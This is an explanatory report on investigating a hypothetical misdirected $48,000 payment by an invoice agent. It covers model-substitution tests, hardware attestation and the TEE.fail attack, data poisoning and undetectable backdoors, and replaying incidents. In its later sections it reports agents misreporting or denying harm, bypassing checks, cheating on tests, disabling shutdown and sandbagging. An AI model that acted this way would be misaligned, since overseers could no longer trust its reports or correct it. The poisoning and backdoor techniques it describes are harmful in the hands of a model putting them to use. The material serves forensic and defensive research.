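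| Payee list and payment limits | Settings log, with the account that made each edit | A supplier really does change banks |

The investigator should first look at changes made between the last correct payment to the supplier and the $48,000 one. If the supplier look-up tool updated itself the night before, its release history may be more useful than any test of the model.

### Testing which model an interface serves

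An operator that rents a model can't hash its weights, but it can send questions and test statistically whether the answers come from the model the provider claims to serve. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) evaluates such tests by how often they wrongly flag an honest provider and how often they miss a substitution.

In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed an early version that collects answers to the same prompts from the interface and from a trusted copy of the model, then measures whether answers from the same source are more alike than answers from different sources. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), Zhu, Ye and colleagues take one answer from the interface and rank it among answers from the trusted copy, typically 100. If the models are the same, the interface's answer is equally likely to land at any rank. Their prompts look like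 ordinary traffic so that a dishonest provider can't recognise the test and switch to the right model.

Providers can also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests, and honest providers differ in their settings. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tries to allow for both. Its tool measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts for temperature (the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words), and counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. A substitute model produces a few of these outliers, whereas an unusual setting tends to shift all the answers together.

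The researchers tested the tool on 26 honest services, sending 200 requests in each test. The false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When another model answered a tenth of the requests, the tool detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The researchers also adapted two earlier tests and calibrated them to tolerate many honest configurations. In the settings where they compared these tests with the tool, the earlier tests detected none of the substitutions.

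The tool was worst at detecting when a provider had substituted the previous release of the same model. In one setting it caught this substitution no more than 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers coming from the older release. This is a serious weakness because an investigator may well want to know whether a provider has moved from one release to the next. An added system prompt can also trigger the alarm. One service that added its own was serving the right model, but the tool raised an alarm in 79% of tests with short answers and 99% with long ones.

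API-TAIL and the rank test both require a copy of the claimed model's weights, which most investigators of closed models don't have. Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test requires only two sets of answers, so an operator that had saved some before the incident could compare them with new ones. But all these tests apply only to the service as it is on the day of testing. Even if someone had run them on the day of the payment, proof that another model answered one request in ten would not show which model had handled the invoice.

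### Checking the recorded output against a model

Someone who has a trusted copy of the weights, usually the provider, can examine the output of the invoice run. Trying to reproduce that output exactly is unreliable, because small rounding differences can change the text. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model gave 80 different answers to the same input in 1,000 runs, even though it always chose the most likely token.

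Their method, Token-DiFR, avoids the need for a full rerun. The checker feeds the recorded text to the trusted copy and asks, at each position, which token it would have chosen next. Many systems choose by adding a random number to the model's score for each possible token and taking the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the random number, which anyone who knows the random seed can reproduce. The checker then subtracts the recorded token's total from the highest total. The result is zero if the trusted copy would have chosen the same token, which happened more than 98% of the time on honest systems.

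Suppose the recorded account number starts with the digit 9, but the trusted copy's total is 5 for that digit and 14 for the digit 2. A gap that large would suggest that different weights, settings or input produced the number. If the trusted copy had also chosen 9, altered weights would be a much less likely explanation.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on compression, wrong settings and simulated bugs, but not on backdoors. It distinguished a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, which a single agent run could easily supply. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When honest providers used different hardware, the method could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 in one of the three models. Averaging over many tokens could also hide one strange digit, so the investigator should check the account number separately.

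The method works best if the provider kept the seed. Without it, the checker can measure how likely the recorded text is under the trusted model, but detecting some changes then takes five to ten times as much text. A dishonest provider can also defeat this simpler check by adjusting the temperature.

Providers could instead save fingerprints of the model's internal activity as it runs. Karvonen and colleagues needed only two tokens to detect heavy compression this way. But *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that a matching fingerprint shows only that a text is consistent with the model. A provider could write any text, run it through the real model afterwards and save the resulting fingerprints.

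Cryptographic proofs that a computation was correct offer stronger guarantees, but they are slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took about 44 minutes per token for a model with seven billion weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a random sample of the steps, and extends the approach to a model with 70 billion weights. However, sampling is likely to miss small, isolated changes. The plan for the larger model has 161 parts. If only one is false, checking 16 of them has about a 10% chance of finding it, but if half are false, the same check will almost certainly find one.

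### Hardware attestation

Some processors can produce a signed record of the software they are running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works for both the main processor and the AI accelerator. The hardware hashes the software as it starts and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A checker then compares the signed hash with the hash of the approved software. The hardware also encrypts the memory so that the machine's owner can't read or change it.

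*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the signed report includes a fresh number chosen by the checker, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. Someone therefore has to request the report before or during the run, because a report requested after the incident describes the machine at the time of the request. The measurement covers what the machine loaded at launch, so it identifies the weights only if the launched software also checks their hash.

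In October 2025, researchers disclosed an attack called TEE.fail that defeats this protection on recent Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek reports that the attacker places a device between the processor and its memory and extracts the signing keys. With those keys, the attacker can run AI software outside the protected hardware while making it appear to run inside. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, says that the researchers forged a report with nonsensical measurements that still passed at Intel's highest trust level. According to the post, Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their products' protection, and AMD plans no update. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says that chip makers chose to accept weaker physical protection in return for speed.

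The attack requires physical access to the server, so an attestation is still good evidence when the suspected intruder is remote, but weaker when the dispute is with whoever controls the building. The invoice company's provider could in principle forge the report if it runs the model on its own servers. If it rents servers from a cloud company, it would need help from someone inside that company's data centre.

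## Looking for poisoned training data and hidden triggers

If the hashes match and the provider confirms that it released these weights, but account 9015 appears nowhere in the text the agent read, the model may have learned the number in training. A valid signature doesn't rule this out, because the publisher signs whatever training produced, including any backdoor.

Training adjusts a model's weights to make each example in the training data more probable, whoever wrote it. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds examples in which a trigger, such as an odd phrase in an invoice's footer, comes before the unwanted behaviour. The other examples show normal behaviour without the trigger. The model learns both patterns, and it passes ordinary tests because they don't contain the trigger.

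An attacker can poison training data at either of two stages. Pretraining, the long first stage, uses huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Fine-tuning is shorter training that fits the model to a task, and its data often comes from contractors or a company's own records. If the invoice company fine-tuned its model on past invoices, it has that dataset, and an investigator should probably check it first.

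### How few documents it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, scattering 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. They also varied the amount of clean data and repeated each set-up with three random seeds, which made 72 models.

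Each poisoned document began with genuine text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured the result by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 it had no such effect. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

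Gibberish is easy to measure, but producing it is very different from making a fraudulent payment. In smaller experiments, the researchers also trained models to switch from English to German and to comply with harmful requests, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language switch. The researchers did not test backdoors that make an agent take harmful actions, or whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The study therefore doesn't show that 250 poisoned web pages could teach an invoice agent to pay account 9015.

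It does show that an investigator can't dismiss poisoning just because the dataset is huge. An auditor who read a random 1% of the documents would expect to find two or three of the 250 poisoned documents, and might mistake them for badly converted web pages.

### What each method requires

| Method | What the investigator needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checking where the data came from | Dated versions and hashes of the dataset; a record of who supplied each part | Low if the records exist |
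| Tracing the behaviour to training examples | Weights, training data, and the harmful input and output | A calculation for every training example |
| Searching for triggers | Weights; for some methods, a description of the behaviour | Hundreds to millions of test outputs |
| Inspecting internal activity | Weights; usually, inputs with and without the trigger | Small for a simple detector, large for a detailed map of the model |
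| Retraining without the suspect data | Training data, code and settings | Anything from a short fine-tuning run to training the model again |

Usually only the developer can use all five methods. Anyone with an open-weight model can search for triggers and inspect its internal activity, but the developer may keep the training data secret, and an attacker who trained the model may have deleted it.

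### Where the data came from

If the provenance record identifies which version of the dataset the training program loaded, the investigator can search that version for the full account number. The number is rare enough that even one match would be a strong lead. The investigator can then use the record to check whether the match came from a supplier's genuine file or from a contractor's upload the week before training.

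The investigator needs the copy of the training data that the developer collected, as with web pages that an agent has read, because a planted edit to Wikipedia may last only an hour on the live site. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training dataset. That is over a thousand times the share of the largest model's training data that the 250 documents made up.

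Developers often filter their data for suspicious material, but *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) points out that an attacker can break into the server and change the data between filtering and training. Hashing the dataset after filtering and again just before training would reveal the change. A developer that hashed only the filtered version would have a record of the clean data but not of the altered data used for training.

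Searching the data can also miss a well-designed attack. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes poisoning that taught models with up to 1.4 billion weights to give a secret response to a secret prompt. The prompt never appears in the training data, because the attacker calculates other text that has the same effect on the model. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests.

### Tracing the payment to training examples

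If a search finds nothing, the investigator can try to calculate which examples contributed most to the payment. The classic tool is the influence function, which estimates how the model would have behaved if one example, z, had been missing from its training data:

Δ(z) ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(payment)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which is higher for text to which the model assigns a lower probability, and n is the number of training examples. The gradient, ∇L, lists how a small change in each weight would change the loss. If the gradients for z and the payment point the same way, training on z also made the payment more probable. H describes how the gradients change as the weights change, and multiplying by its inverse corrects for this. A positive Δ(z) means the payment would have been less probable without z.

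For a model with seven billion weights, H has 49 quintillion entries, so investigators must approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss and that removing one example makes only a small difference. The formula is more reliable for simple models than for large neural networks. When Shan and colleagues used it to trace a backdoor in a small image classifier, both precision and recall were below 69%. On a larger image dataset, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

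The results are poor partly because poisoning is a group effect. If 250 documents together created a backdoor, removing any one of them would hardly change the model, so each may get a low score.

Shan and colleagues therefore designed a method that judges examples in groups. It starts with the full training data and one harmful input and output, then repeats three steps:

1. Use gradients to sort the examples into two groups by their effect on the model.
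2. Adjust the model to forget one group, which is much cheaper than retraining it.
3. Check the harmful output. If it is at least as probable as before, the forgotten group was innocent, and the tool discards it.

When the tool can't discard any more examples, those that remain are suspected of being poisoned. Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 incidents each, the tool had a precision of at least 98.4% and a recall of at least 96.8%. Each trace took between two minutes and three and a half hours. Attackers who disguised their examples mostly made their own attack much less effective. In one test, adding 10,000 decoys cut the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 21%, while the tool's precision was still 94.1%.

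The same method can help tell an attack from a malfunction. An ordinary error tends to depend on the training data as a whole, so forgetting either group of data changes the error, and the tool can't rule out either group as a cause. The researchers tested this on 500 ordinary errors and 2,000 errors that they had caused by altering the input, and the tool never identified poisoning as the cause.

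However, all of these models were classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, and the largest dataset had 2.6 million examples. The standard backdoor tests poisoned a tenth of the data. It is far from clear that the method would find 250 poisoned documents in a language model's training data, although it might suit a company's own fine-tuning data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Its tool looks for the participants responsible for the poisoning.

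### Searching for the trigger

An investigator without the training data can look for the trigger in the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, describes a scanner that exploits backdoored models' tendency to memorise their poisoned examples, which they often do. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing words. It then collects phrases that recur in the output and tests each one by placing it before ordinary prompts.

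When a prompt contains a trigger, the model tends to give the trigger little attention while processing the rest of the prompt. Its output also tends to be more predictable and to differ from what it would otherwise produce. The scanner ranks the phrases by these three signs. It works without any knowledge of the backdoor, and it doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

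*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor that always pays account 9015 might meet that condition, but one that makes the agent generally careless with money probably would not.

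The scanner also depends on the model leaking its poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have triggered it. The test may understate the leakage because it used one setting for choosing words, while Microsoft used 510. Still, a trigger based on meaning seems harder to find than a fixed phrase.

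*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of trigger searches, covering about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. It assumes that the investigator has the weights and knows what behaviour to look for, but lacks the training data and a clean copy of the model. An investigator who knows about the payment to 9015 is in a similar position. One method tried each of about 24,000 tokens in about 150 prompts, or 3.6 million tests per model, and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

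Those figures overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list of candidates and inserted each candidate in the right place. Methods that had to construct a trigger from scratch never found the real one. They found only jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave even though nobody planted them.

Jailbreaks also cause false alarms. In one model meant to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens flipped the label. Planted triggers bypassed the part of the model that normally controls the behaviour more than jailbreaks did, so Hughes and colleagues removed most of the false leads by measuring this bypass for each candidate. Without such a check, finding a phrase that makes the model misbehave is not evidence that someone planted it.

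If a backdoor caused the payment, its trigger was probably in the saved context window. An investigator can therefore try phrases from that text before searching the whole vocabulary, which is an advantage over someone who scans a model before use. However, the trigger may be the date, the supplier's name or the size of the bill rather than a phrase.

### Inspecting the model's internal activity

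When a model processes a trigger, its internal activity often changes in a recognisable way. A linear probe is a simple detector that computes a weighted sum of that activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that scored a triggered case above a normal one more than 99% of the time, even when the researchers built them without the trigger. The investigator could run such a probe on the invoice's context window. But the tests covered only a few models, which researchers had backdoored themselves, and an attacker who knew about the probe could train a model to evade it.

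Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used this on models with one and eight billion weights that switched to French or German after a trigger. The features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the trigger. They also found that features that detect a trigger do not necessarily control the behaviour, so an investigator should suppress the suspect feature and see whether the payment changes.

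Finding an unknown trigger from the behaviour it causes is much harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic models.

Attackers can also try to hide a backdoor by training the model to match the original's internal activity on ordinary inputs. Hughes and colleagues found that this roughly doubled the computing power needed. Backdoors meant to make the model's tone negative still worked in most of the smaller models, but those meant to stop it refusing harmful requests mostly failed. Every model with eight billion weights lost much of its general ability.

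### Retraining without the suspect data

The most direct test is to retrain the model without the suspect examples. If it no longer pays 9015, those examples were probably necessary for the behaviour. Training involves chance, so the investigator should repeat the run with several random seeds. A useful control is to remove the same number of innocent examples instead, to check whether removing any data of that amount changes the result.

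For a small fine-tuning dataset this may take only hours. For pretraining it is usually far too expensive, but developers often save copies of the model during training. In their language-switching tests, Souly and colleagues resumed training a public model from a copy saved halfway through. An investigator could likewise start from the last copy saved before the suspect data entered. If that copy already pays 9015 when given the invoice, the suspect data did not introduce the behaviour.

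If the behaviour survives retraining, the removed examples may still have been poisoned. If an attacker planted 500 documents and the investigator removed half of them, the remaining 250 would be enough to create the backdoor.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Some backdoors are undetectable in a precise mathematical sense. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it change the model's decision on any application by altering the application very slightly.

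They give two main constructions. One can add a backdoor to any classifier, using the mathematics of digital signatures. Someone who can only send inputs and see the answers can't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ. The other construction remains undetectable when the investigator has all the weights and training data, but it applies to a simpler kind of model, which computes:

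Φ(x) = cos(2π(Gx + b)), then h(x) = the sign of w · Φ(x)

Here x is the loan application as a list of numbers, G and b are random numbers chosen before training, and w contains the learned weights. The sign of the result decides the loan. The dishonest trainer chooses G so that multiplying it by the secret key, k, gives almost exactly a whole number plus ½ in every row. Adding k to the application therefore shifts every cosine by half a turn. Because cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every feature changes sign, which reverses the decision.

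G looks like ordinary random numbers to anyone without the key. Telling the difference would require solving the continuous learning with errors problem. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible because an efficient solution would also solve hard problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The proof depends on that belief and covers only tests that run in a realistic amount of time.

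Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the second kind with two standard Python libraries, and their statistical tests did not detect it. This shows that an attacker wouldn't need special cryptographic software. It is weaker evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, because they ran only a few tests and a better one might still detect it. Most of the tests also used an approximate way of choosing G that the original proof may not cover.

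The proof is less alarming for the invoice case because the attacker has to control the training itself, not just slip documents into the data. Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoned data alone would probably leave detectable traces. Their strongest construction also covers simple classifiers, not language models. They present it as a proof of concept and leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods.

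Still, no scan can prove that a model from an untrusted trainer is free of backdoors. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has one. A clean result from a scanner that catches 36 in 41, with no false alarms, reduces this to just over 1%. But if the scanner can't detect the kind of backdoor suspected, the chance is still 10%. The report of a clean scan should therefore list the kinds of backdoor the scanner has caught in tests.

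Saving the triggering input might not prove that someone planted a hidden trigger either, because tiny changes to an input can also flip the answers of honestly trained classifiers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest safeguards that don't rely on detection, such as making the trainer prove that it ran the agreed program on random numbers it did not choose. A company has to arrange this before training.

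### When harmful data is innocent

Even when an investigator proves that certain training data caused the behaviour, that data may have been included by accident. Flawed data can also cause behaviour that seems unrelated to the flaw. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, in some cases saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

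When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the broad misbehaviour did not appear, although the code was the same. The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant's conduct. An invoice company could cause something similar by fine-tuning its agent on the records of a clerk who routinely skipped checks and hid the omissions. The agent might then misbehave in tasks unrelated to invoices, even though no attacker was involved.

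Traits can also pass from one model to another through data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. After they fine-tuned a second model on the lists, it named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12%. Misalignment passed between models in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different base models.

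Searching the data for account numbers or suspicious words would not explain such a case. The provenance record therefore needs to name the model that generated any synthetic data, so that the investigator can test that model for the same behaviour. A developer may have passed on the trait without knowing about it.

Some triggers are deliberate but not hostile. Microsoft mentions triggers that identify a model, so its owner can prove that someone has copied it. Bullwinkel and colleagues also note that a well-meaning developer may include poisoned data by accident. In that case, someone other than the developer carried out the attack.

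Suppose the invoice company fine-tuned its agent on 4,000 past payments, and 60 of them went to account 9015. Investigators would need to find out how those 60 records got into the training data.

| Finding | If someone planted them | If they are an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Account 9015 | It belongs to a stranger, or to someone linked to the person who added the records | The supplier used it until 2023 |
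| The records | They match no real payments, or differ from the bank's copies | They match the bank's copies |
| Where the number appears | Only beside an odd phrase, while near-identical records without the phrase show 2206 | In every record from the same period |
| How they arrived | One login added them after the final check and hid the change | A routine export brought them in with thousands of others |
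| Activity before the loss | Someone tried the phrase on the agent with small invoices | Nobody sent unusual test invoices |

The pairs of near-identical records would be especially strong evidence of an attack, because few legitimate processes produce them. But researchers make such pairs to study backdoors, and one of their datasets could have ended up in the company's files by mistake. Evidence that someone concealed the change or stood to receive the money is harder to explain innocently.

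Even then, someone may have stolen the login that added the records. Shan and colleagues also warn that an attacker could craft an incident that their tool would trace to an innocent data supplier, and they want a person to confirm any finding before anyone acts on it.

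## Replaying the incident to see whether the model would do it without an attacker

The investigator eventually has to run the agent without the suspected cause, whether that is a line of small print, a supplier record or 60 training examples. Because the agent's choices vary between runs, the investigator runs the rebuilt incident many times, does the same with a control that lacks only the suspected cause, and compares how often the money goes to the wrong account.

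If the agent pays 9015 about equally often with and without the small print, the cause is something that both versions share. It could be an innocent old supplier record, a forged record or a tampered model, so the investigator has to repeat the comparison for each of these. If the agent never pays 9015, either the rebuilt incident lacks something that helped cause the original payment or the payment was a rare event.

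### Measuring the effect

Wang and colleagues automated this kind of comparison in ROGUE-AI, a system they published in November 2026. They treat an incident report as a causal claim with five parts: a task T, an environment E, a hazard H, an action a* and a harm h. The hazard is the part of the environment identified in the report as the cause. In the invoice case, the task is to pay the supplier, the environment includes the mailbox and the bank connection, and the hazard is the small print. The action is the payment call to 9015, and the harm is the loss of $48,000.

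The effect of the hazard on a model M is the difference between two probabilities:

τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

The "do" means that the experimenter inserts or removes the hazard. Comparing past invoices with and without small print would be weaker evidence, because the two groups might also differ in other ways, such as the size of the bill. If τ is above zero, the hazard makes the harm more likely.

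Wang and colleagues set five conditions for a valid replay:

| Condition | What it requires | In the invoice replay |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable hazard | Some course of action causes the harm when the hazard is present | A script that obeys every instruction pays 9015 |
| Harm needs the hazard | No course of action causes the harm in the control | The same script pays 2206 in the control |
| Minimal difference | The two versions differ only in the hazard | Neutral text of the same length replaces the small print |
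| Natural path | Ordinary work on the task leads to the hazard, with no stronger push than in the incident | The agent has to read the invoice in order to pay it |
| Fidelity to the report | Every element comes from the report or its sources, and neutral defaults fill the gaps | Nobody adds a deadline or a rule that the company didn't have |

Investigators can compare how often the harm occurs in replays with and without the hazard. The difference between the two rates is an unbiased estimate of the hazard's effect in the replay if the model can reach the hazard, the harm can't happen without it, and nothing else differs between the two versions. Whether the estimate also applies to the original incident depends on whether the model reaches the hazard by a natural path and how closely the replay matches the incident report.

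Requiring that the harm occur only when the hazard is present suits a researcher testing one named cause, but it could mislead an investigator who wants to know whether the agent would have paid without an attacker. Suppose a genuine old supplier record also lists account 9015. Deleting that record from both versions would make the effect of the small print easier to measure, but it would also remove the innocent explanation for the payment, so the investigator should leave it in.

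### How many runs are enough

Suppose the agent pays 9015 in 8 of 15 runs with the small print and in none of 15 control runs. Fisher's exact test starts from the assumption that the small print made no difference, so that the 8 wrong payments could have fallen anywhere among the 30 runs. The chance that all 8 would fall in the version with the small print is:

C(15, 8) / C(30, 8) = 6,435 / 5,852,925 ≈ 0.001

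C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The test is one-sided because it counts only results in the direction the investigator predicted. A chance of about one in 1,000 makes luck a poor explanation. Wang and colleagues call a reported cause "supported" if this chance is below 0.05 after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which accounts for some results looking convincing by luck when a researcher runs many tests.

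The clean control runs don't show that the agent would never make the payment unprompted. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range for the true rate, extends to about 20% after 0 harmful runs in 15, and to about 11% after 0 in 30. An agent that pays the wrong account one time in 20 would complete 15 runs without an error 46% of the time. At that error rate, the investigator would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

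Even that may be too few replays, since an agent that errs once in 1,000 invoices would make about ten wrong payments a year at a company that pays 10,000. Replays can show that the small print makes the payment far more likely, but they can seldom rule out a very rare mistake.

### Replications of 96 reported incidents

Wang and colleagues used AI agents to collect 253 incident reports, check them against more detailed sources and rebuild some of them offline. This produced 108 replications of 96 incidents, for about $3.28 each. Ordinary code checked the files, ledgers and sent mail for harm at the end of each run. In 77 of the 136 harmful runs by Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent omitted or denied the harm in its final message.

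Five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard, compared with at most 1% of control runs. The researchers also report reproducing the harm in 89% of the 108 replications, but that figure is generous. A single harmful run was enough for a replication to count, and the five models initially reproduced the harm in only 57. Older or weaker models reproduced it in another 23. A further 16 succeeded after the researchers made changes, such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a product detail that the report had left out. Only 32 replications met the statistical standard for a supported cause.

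In the Replit replication, the models together wiped the live data in about half the runs, but the rate varied between models. The agent has to repair a search function in a demonstration program, and running the program's tests is a normal way to check the repair. Those tests rebuild a table in the shared database, which wipes 1,206 live records. GPT-5.6-luna never wiped them in its 6 main runs or 60 repeats. When the researchers ran two other models inside commercial coding tools, both asked for permission first. An investigator therefore needs to replay the incident with the same agent, since an average over other agents may be far from that agent's rate.

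The catalogue also shows that successful laboratory attacks are a poor guide to the cause of a real loss. Prompt injection accounted for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products, but only 2 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm. The replications partly support this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 26% of runs without an attacker and in none of the 138 runs with untrusted instructions. But attacks through malicious plug-ins were much more successful, and when these are included, three of the five models did more harm with an attacker than without one.

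ROGUE-AI tests current models, which are often not the ones involved in the incidents, and works without the companies' logs. A supported result therefore shows that the reported cause can produce the harm in a current model, but not that it did so in the original incident. For most of the 12 incidents that no model reproduced, the report left out what had led the agent to the harmful step, so the failure to reproduce them doesn't show that the reports were false.

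The results also depend on who rebuilds the incident. When a different model rebuilt 11 incidents from the same records, without seeing the first versions, the two versions agreed in only 6 cases on whether the incident repeated. The invoice company needs to guess much less, because it has the transcript, the standing instructions and the tools, and can ask the provider for the same model.

### Telling a mistake from misalignment

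If the replay points to a malfunction, the investigator still has to find out whether the agent knew it was doing something wrong. The post *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* calls this problem model forensics and explains that the answer affects the remedy. A filter that blocks destructive actions until a person approves them may be enough for a confused model, but a model that is deliberately subverting its developer may find a way around the filter.

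The research behind the post appears in *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper that studies concerning behaviour in six test environments. The researchers read the model's written reasoning for possible explanations, then change the environment to test them. Because nobody knows the true cause in advance, they rely on agreement between independent experiments.

One of the studies involved Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The user asked it to add an automatic check for type errors (places where a program uses the wrong kind of data) and then commit its work, which saves it to the project's history. The project already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked the commit. Kimi could either fix them all or bypass the check, which the instructions did not allow. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs. Its reasoning included remarks that fixing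 the errors would be a lot of work and that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

The researchers worked out what each explanation would predict:

1. If Kimi was avoiding effort, it should use the workaround less often when there were fewer errors to fix. The rate fell smoothly as the number of errors fell.
2. If Kimi mistakenly thought that it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes recommend this when asked about the situation in the third person. It never did.
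3. If Kimi knew that the user would disapprove, it might try to hide the workaround. The researchers let it choose between a narrow review that would miss the workaround and a broad one that would find it. Kimi did not choose the narrow review more often after cheating than after doing the work properly.

They concluded that Kimi had a real tendency to avoid effort, but found no substantial evidence that it believed it was acting against the user's wishes. They admit the review test could have missed such a belief, because Kimi may have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to cut corners but not to hide it.

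Later evidence suggests that the last possibility should be taken seriously. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models coding tasks that included a test contradicting the correct solution. The newer Kimi K3 cheated in 83 of 120 attempts by writing a solution that passed the faulty test, but in 70 of those it clearly explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the test. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 attempts and never explained the conflict. So although concealment can be evidence that a model knew it was breaking a rule, openness is only weak evidence that it didn't know.

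### Testing whether a warning would have helped

If a model causes harm because it doesn't know about a hazard, a clear warning should prevent it. Wang and colleagues tested this on replications that their five models had often failed, most of which involved no attacker. When a note after each tool result named the hazard and its consequence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 in 40 runs, and the other models in at most 62%. With a neutral note of the same length, the models caused harm in 83% to 98% of runs. Sonnet still caused harm in 58% of runs when the note named the hazard but not its consequence. In the Replit case, an agent told only that two systems share a database is apparently more likely to cause harm than one also told that its next command will erase the live records.

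The researchers also stopped 208 harmful runs just before the harmful step and let the same model choose that step again five times, with one edit at a time. In 118 runs, at least one edit cut the harm by half or more when a neutral note did not. The most common causes were that the task asked for the harmful step (63 runs) and that the agent had never seen the hazard (53 runs). Some runs had several causes. Removing an attacker's text had this effect in only 13 runs.

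In another 42 runs, the agent had seen the hazard and no edit helped. These runs are harder to classify because the agent may not have connected what it saw with its action. The researchers examined the transcripts of 164 harmful runs by two of the models and found none in which the agent named the hazard in its own text before acting. An investigator would need more evidence before calling such a run misaligned.

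### Alarming behaviour with ordinary causes

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which suspicious behaviour turned out to have a benign explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 received search results that testers had altered to include false and damaging claims about Anthropic, its developer. The model made up different results, which looked like deception to protect the company. Anthropic investigated and found that the model had taken the altered results for a prompt injection attack, which it had been trained to ignore.

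The invoice agent could make a similar mistake. A supplier might send a genuine notice of new bank details, and the agent might treat it as an attack and keep paying the old account. The agent's reasoning would then mention an attack that never happened.

In another case, models solving mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority, although the behaviour had looked like self-preservation. The behaviour disappeared when the researchers stated that the shutdown came first.

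DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a test whose documents described what would happen if it scored too well. It had often read the documents as an instruction to underperform and was trying to comply, though it looked as if it wanted to avoid the consequences of a high score.

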